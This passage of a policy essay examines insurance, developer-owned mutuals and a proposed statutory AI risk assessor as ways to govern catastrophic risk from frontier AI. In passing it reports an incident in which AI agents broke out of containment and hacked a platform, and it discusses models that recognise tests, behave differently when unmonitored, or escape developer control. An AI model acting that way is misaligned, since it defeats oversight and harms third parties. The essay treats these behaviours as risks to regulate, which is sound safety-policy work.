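Trout sees an advantage in pooling, because competing insurers hesitate to pay for safety research that also benefits rivals who don't contribute. American nuclear insurers formed a pool that has a monopoly on cover for harm to the public and sends specialist engineers to inspect power plants. Trout would also limit each developer's liability so that insurers know the most they could lose, and suggests that raising the limit much above $200bn would do little to make developers more careful.

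### An insurer owned by the developers

Frontier developers could also insure one another. The customers of a mutual insurer own it, so when one member has an accident, the others help to pay. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They complain that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation of what went wrong.

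All three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which CSIS counts among the specialist insurers in this market. Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he is a research fellow there. The company could gain business if governments came to rely on insurers to oversee AI. Trout's 2024 paper, which he wrote as an independent researcher, made largely the same argument.

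Mutuals have improved safety before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. The nuclear industry is a closer precedent. American utilities that belong to the industry's mutual must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

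A mutual partly answers Weil's objection to verifiers chosen by developers. In the biological case, the people judging whether the ten-point limit was too generous would work for an insurer owned largely by the developer's competitors, who would understand the technology and would pay if that judgment was wrong. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a related proposal. If the damages from a catastrophe exceeded what the responsible company could pay, every frontier developer would be liable for a share. Developers might then form a mutual voluntarily, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

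However, a mutual for frontier AI might have only about six members. They would all save money if the mutual set weak standards, and they might all be making the same mistake. Members could also use the standards to keep new companies out, or use incident reviews to learn a rival's secrets. The nuclear institute could take its warnings to a government regulator, and a mutual for AI developers would need one as well. Trout says that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

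### Losses larger than any insurer's capital

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1bn of cover. Each year there is a 5% chance of an ordinary accident that costs $100m, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. On average, the insurer expects to pay $5m a year for ordinary accidents but only $1m a year for catastrophes, because it never pays more than $1bn for one.

Now suppose the developer weakens a safeguard and doubles the chance of catastrophe. The insurer's expected claims rise from $6m to $7m a year, while the expected damage to the public rises by $1bn. Even an insurer that noticed the change immediately would have reason to raise the premium by only about a thousandth of the added damage. Raising the cover to $100bn would increase that share to a tenth, if any insurer could sell that much.

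American property and casualty insurers have about $1 trillion of surplus, all of which already backs policies on houses, cars and businesses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He accepts that no private insurer could cover a loss of that size and that extreme risks would barely affect the premium. He would require insurance for harms that insurers can afford to cover and use other measures for the rest.

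The mutual has the same limit. If six members each promised $10bn, they could pay 6% of a $1 trillion loss. They might pay even less, because a catastrophe caused by one developer could lead governments to shut down the others, and the members would lose their income just as they had to pay.

Weil's strongest reply is that precautions that prevent ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after safeguards and containment failed. He argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures, so an insurer that demanded better containment to avoid hacking claims would also reduce the larger danger. This is convincing for hacking, where insurers see many small incidents, but less so for biological attacks. A failed attempt to grow a pathogen usually hurts nobody and leads to no claim, so the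 insurer would have little reason to pay for a better filter.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. A separate company holds the money, and the developer pays the investors a regular fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money. This removes the danger that an insurer goes bankrupt before it can pay, but investors would still have to put up enough money beforehand. They would also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction.

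Weil suggests that governments could share the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism through a programme that caps total payments at $100bn a year. This would help survivors, but it could make developers less careful if they didn't pay for the protection.

He would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. In the example, the catastrophe costs the public an average of $1bn a year before the developer weakens the safeguard. If near misses happen once every ten years, a $10bn penalty for each would cost the developer the same on average. Courts could impose the penalty before a catastrophe left nobody to collect it, though a developer might not be able to pay $10bn either. To set the amount, the court would also need to know how likely the catastrophe had been, so it would have to rely on an estimator.

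Weil reaches a similar point with insurers. Because the premium barely reflects the worst risks, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For those risks, the insurer would be giving an opinion on losses it could never pay. Readers would have to judge that opinion much as they judge an appointed actuary's, by asking who gave it, how they reached it and what they would lose by slanting it.

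## What an appointed AI risk assessor would need in law and practice

None of the three main frontier AI bills in the United States would create an appointed AI risk assessor, meaning a qualified person at each developer with a legal duty to estimate and report catastrophic risk. Many features of such a role could come from insurance law and published AI proposals. Any feature below without a named source is a new suggestion.

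### The AI Architect as a starting point

The nearest published proposal is the statutory AI Architect of NiFhaolain and colleagues. The architect would examine a system's purpose for human rights problems, check the data and features the model relies on, and certify the model before anyone used it. If the developer later made a substantive change, the architect would have to review the system again.

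Companies already employ ethics leads but can ignore their advice or abolish their jobs. NiFhaolain and colleagues therefore want a statute to set the architect's duties. Architects accused of misconduct would have to justify their decisions to experts in the field, who can tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one better than lay people can.

The law would also have to define the work that only assessors may do. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but regulators have had trouble reserving the practice because it overlaps with ordinary software development. An AI risk assessor's work would be easier to define, since the law could reserve a single task, signing the catastrophic risk opinion at a handful of companies.

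The AI Architect proposal concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights, and it doesn't specify an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The architect either signs off a model or refuses, so a regulator couldn't tell from a signature whether the architect thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 3,000 or 1 in a million.

The architect could also veto a release by refusing to sign. This gives the architect's judgement force, but it makes one employee the target of everyone who wants the product released. An appointed actuary has no veto, because the insurer can reject the advice. For AI, it might work better if the assessor reported the risk and the regulator had ten working days to object before the developer could release the model. The assessor would then only have to describe the risk, and the regulator would take responsibility for accepting it.

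### Evaluators who work for the government

The SAFE AI Act would give much of this work to officials. Its sponsors published an outline in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe government evaluators inside the companies who would test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

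These evaluators would not depend on the developer for their salaries, which is a clear advantage over an appointed actuary. Testing before internal use also matters, because a model could escape its developer's control before any customer uses it.

But the government has its own interests. A president who wanted the country to lead in AI, or wanted a new model for the armed forces, could pressure evaluators much as a chief executive could. Evaluators who didn't belong to a profession could give in without risking the loss of a professional title.

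*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar system. A standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The government could eventually let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework was good enough.

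ARI would also require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out the framework. That officer shouldn't also be the risk assessor, because they would be judging their own safeguards, as Equitable Life's chief executive judged his own bonus policy.

Supervision of this kind gives officials a lot of discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work, and that frontier AI is such a case. An appointed assessor could limit the discretion somewhat. Officials would still run tests and decide whether to allow a release, but there would be a record if they overruled the assessor's signed estimate.

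### Appointment, pay and removal

If the developer's board appoints the assessor, managers are more likely to cooperate, but the assessor may feel indebted to the board. If the regulator appoints the assessor, managers may treat them as an inspector and volunteer as little as possible. British insurers choose their own Chief Actuary, subject to the regulator's approval, and the same compromise would suit AI developers.

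A committee of independent directors should choose the assessor, since the chief executive is usually the person most committed to a release date. Such committees may soon exist, because Stan reports that under the White House accord the six companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A developer could use its committee to appoint an assessor before any law required it.

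A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators could still worry about losing next year's contract. The regulator could deal with that worry by paying assessors from a levy on developers. This would make assessors more dependent on the regulator, so the law should fix their pay in advance.

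Assessors should not hold shares in the developer either. If an assessor had $2m of shares and expected a delayed release to cut their price by 10%, recommending the delay would cost the assessor $200,000.

NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest that the law could treat firing an architect for doing the job as wrongful dismissal. A House discussion draft from June 2026 includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. However, employment claims take months, and by then the developer might have released the model. American insurers must disclose disagreements with an actuary they replace, but that process can take five weeks.

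It would also help if the developer needed the regulator's consent to remove its assessor and could not release a new model while the post was vacant. Forcing out the assessor a week before a launch would then delay the launch. The main drawback is that an incompetent assessor would be harder to remove, so the regulator should be able to suspend one and put a deputy in charge.

### Access and reports

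An AI risk assessor would need access to the model the developer plans to release, a version without safeguards, and logs of misuse. They would also need to speak privately with staff, and should be able to order new tests at the developer's expense. For example, if the developer had given its model an hour to break into a test network, the assessor could ask for a test that gave it a week.

The law could give assessors access on request or at all times. Permanent access is better, because managers can tell from a request what the assessor suspects. But permanent access creates a security risk, since someone could steal the assessor's copy of a model. Assessors could instead work on the developer's computers, with a record of their activity that only the regulator could read.

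Several events should lead to a report:

| Event | When the report is due | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plans to release a new model or use it internally | Before it does so | Testing under the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Developer plans a substantive change, such as giving the model new tools | Before the change | AI Architect |
| Automation of the developer's AI research changes materially | Within four business days | ARI, which puts this duty on the developer |
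| Assessor reasonably believes that the risk may exceed the legal limit | Within 24 hours, to the regulator and the board | British insurance law, but the deadline is new |
| Developer rejects the assessor's advice | The same day, from the developer | Australian insurance rules, but the deadline is new |
| A year passes without any of these | At the end of the year | Insurance practice |

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it is. Under Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found the danger on the first day of a three-week assessment could therefore wait more than three weeks to report it. Under the 24-hour rule in the table, the 24 hours would start as soon as the assessor had reasonable grounds for concern.

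### Liability and peer review

NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of 229 regulated professions in Ireland must carry insurance against negligence claims, as an AI Architect would. This insurance works for a surveyor who misses a crack in a wall, because the policy can pay for the repair. If an AI risk assessor had a $10m policy and missed a danger that caused $1 trillion in damage, the policy would cover 0.001% of it.

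Full personal liability would compensate almost nobody, and it would drive away careful people with savings to lose. An assessor with no liability could sign without reading the file. A reasonable compromise is to make assessors liable, up to a fixed amount, for dishonesty and for skipping required steps, but not for an honest estimate that turns out wrong. The developer should remain liable for the damage whatever the assessor signed. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

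Outside peer review would catch some of the mistakes that liability doesn't deter. A reviewer could read the finished report, which is cheap, or make a separate estimate before reading it. A separate estimate costs far more, but the first assessor's figure can't influence it. It seems worth the money for each developer's most capable model.

For other models, the regulator could redo the work behind a random sample of opinions. ARI wants the government to keep doing a share of examinations itself, partly so that it can reproduce the work of private verifiers. If the regulator rechecked one opinion in five, an assessor who had slanted five opinions would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked. When two estimates differ widely, the regulator should see both, because an average would hide the disagreement.

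### A specimen opinion

An opinion needs a definition of catastrophe. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable. The invented opinion below, about an imaginary developer, uses the same size of harm and adds a probability.

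> This opinion covers the risk of cyberattacks by people who use version 4.1 of the developer's model, with the tools and safeguards listed in the annex, for six months from 1 March. On 10 January, before testing began, the regulator set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that the model will enable, within those six months, a cyberattack that costs more than $1bn or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The assessor considers any estimate of that chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500 reasonable. The developer's estimate of 1 in 5,000 is within this range, but part of the range is above the limit, so there is a significant risk that the model exceeds it. The assessor relied on the developer's records of misuse and compared a sample with the original logs. The assessor also relied on two outside security specialists, named in the annex, for estimates of how often attackers would succeed,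 and could not verify those estimates. The assessor gives no opinion on loss of control, because the model sometimes recognised tests and nobody could measure how often. The assessor did not examine biological risks. This opinion lapses if the developer adds tools or weakens a safeguard, or if anyone steals the model.

The range comes from two uncertain numbers. The assessor expects between two and 20 serious attempts at such an attack in six months, and thinks the model adds between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500, which allows for the assessor having underestimated both.

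A regulator could use these figures to set conditions. Suppose that offering the model's hacking abilities only to vetted customers would keep attempts to ten at most. The top of the range would then fall to 1 in 1,000, which meets the limit, and the developer could release the model on those terms.

The assessor would publish the whole range, unlike an insurer's actuary, because reading about an AI catastrophe doesn't make it more likely. The assessor would put details that could help an attacker in a confidential annex.

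### When the assessor should decline

The specimen opinion gives a range for cyberattack risk, with an upper end 40 times the lower, but no range for loss of control. The assessor should decline to give a range when the evidence puts no useful upper limit on the risk, not merely because the range would be wide. For example, 300 clean trials set no such limit if nobody knows how many of them the model recognised as tests. The assessor could still write down a probability, but it would be a personal belief that readers might mistake for a finding.

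An assessor should also decline to sign an opinion if the developer refuses an important test or plans to release a different version from the one examined, if the assessor has a conflict of interest, or if there is too little time. If managers allow four days for tests that need three weeks, the assessor should report that instead of signing a weaker opinion.

The law would have to specify what happens when an assessor cannot give an opinion. Letting developers release models without one would reward them for making their models hard to assess, but always blocking release would put assessors under great pressure to invent a number. The regulator should therefore decide each case and publish its reasons. For example, if a model had no opinion on loss of control, the regulator might allow its release if it was clearly weaker than others already in use, and refuse if it was the most capable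 model yet.

### Too few qualified people

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them work for the companies that build them. This group is too small to supply thousands of assessors, but the profession would need far fewer, because ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have spent at least $100m on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. If six companies each needed an assessor, a deputy and an outside reviewer for each of three kinds of risk, they would need 54 people, plus their staff.

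Licences for one kind of risk would widen the choice of assessors, since a biosecurity specialist wouldn't need to understand hacking. NiFhaolain and colleagues expect AI Architects to specialise as doctors have. Regulators could also share their experts. The Actuaries Institute (2024), which represents Australian actuaries, asked the Australian government to fund a central expert body to help existing regulators with AI.

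This answers the objection about numbers better than the one about independence, because many of the 54 would be former employees of the developers, with friends there and perhaps hopes of returning. A law could make them wait two years before assessing a former employer, but by then much of what they knew about its systems would be out of date. Letting them assess a competitor immediately would keep their knowledge current, though the competitor might worry about its secrets.

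### No equivalent of solvency

Insurers must meet a legal solvency standard, but no law sets a maximum probability of AI catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a blueprint for federal AI law relied on severe-risk evaluations and audits whose methods don't yet exist.

A legislature can set a limit on risk without waiting for a scientific finding. European lawmakers decided how much risk to accept when they required insurers to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, and AI needs a similar decision. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

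The limit would have to take account of the whole industry. If six developers each released four models a year, and each model had the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe that the specimen opinion allows, the combined chance would be about 2.4% a year, assuming the risks were independent. To keep the combined chance near 1 in 1,000, the regulator would have to limit each model to about 1 in 24,000. Even the developer's own estimate for the imaginary model in the specimen opinion would be above that limit.

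Estimating such small probabilities may be impossible, in which case the regulator could set limits on what models can do in tests, as ARI suggests. For example, a developer might need stronger safeguards once its model could break into a realistic company network without help in 5% of attempts. An assessor can check the success rate directly, but somebody still has to judge how much risk that rate poses to the public, so even a rough probability estimate remains useful.

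The wording of the limit also matters. Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have set a high bar for government action, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A rule that requires proof of imminent danger would make an assessor's probability range almost useless, because a 1 in 500 chance of disaster does not prove that disaster is imminent.

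### Releases faster than reports

For a developer that changes its models weekly, a yearly opinion would be too slow and a full assessment of every update would be impossible. The assessor could instead approve limits on changes. The developer could keep updating a model under the same opinion as long as it added no tools and kept every safeguard, and the model passed an agreed set of automated tests after each change.

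Each test should compare the new version with the one the assessor examined. Suppose the rule instead allowed an increase of two percentage points in hacking success over the previous week's version. A model that improved by one point a week would pass every time, but after six months its success rate would be 26 points higher than that of the model covered by the opinion.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An assessor's 24-hour report could supply the evidence. The bills themselves may cause more delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

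Some tests take a long time even under a fast procedure. If the assessor needs a month to test whether a model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored, the developer must either wait or release the model without the result. Competitors might not wait, so a rule requiring developers to wait would have to apply to all of them.

### False assurance

Few customers would read the part of the specimen opinion that excludes loss of control, and the developer could truthfully advertise that a licensed professional had assessed the model.

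The law could forbid developers from using an assessor's opinion in advertising and require any summary of it to begin with what the assessor did not assess. More importantly, the opinion should not protect the developer from lawsuits, because that protection would give the developer more reason to seek a reassuring opinion.

Developers already publish reassuring verdicts on their own models, so abolishing the assessor's signed opinion wouldn't end unfounded reassurance. An assessor can at least decline to give such a verdict. The regulator should publish how often each assessor declines, and for which risks. If an assessor had given 20 clean opinions in a row on the risk of losing control of a model, when nobody knew how to measure that risk, the regulator would have good reason to review the assessor's files.
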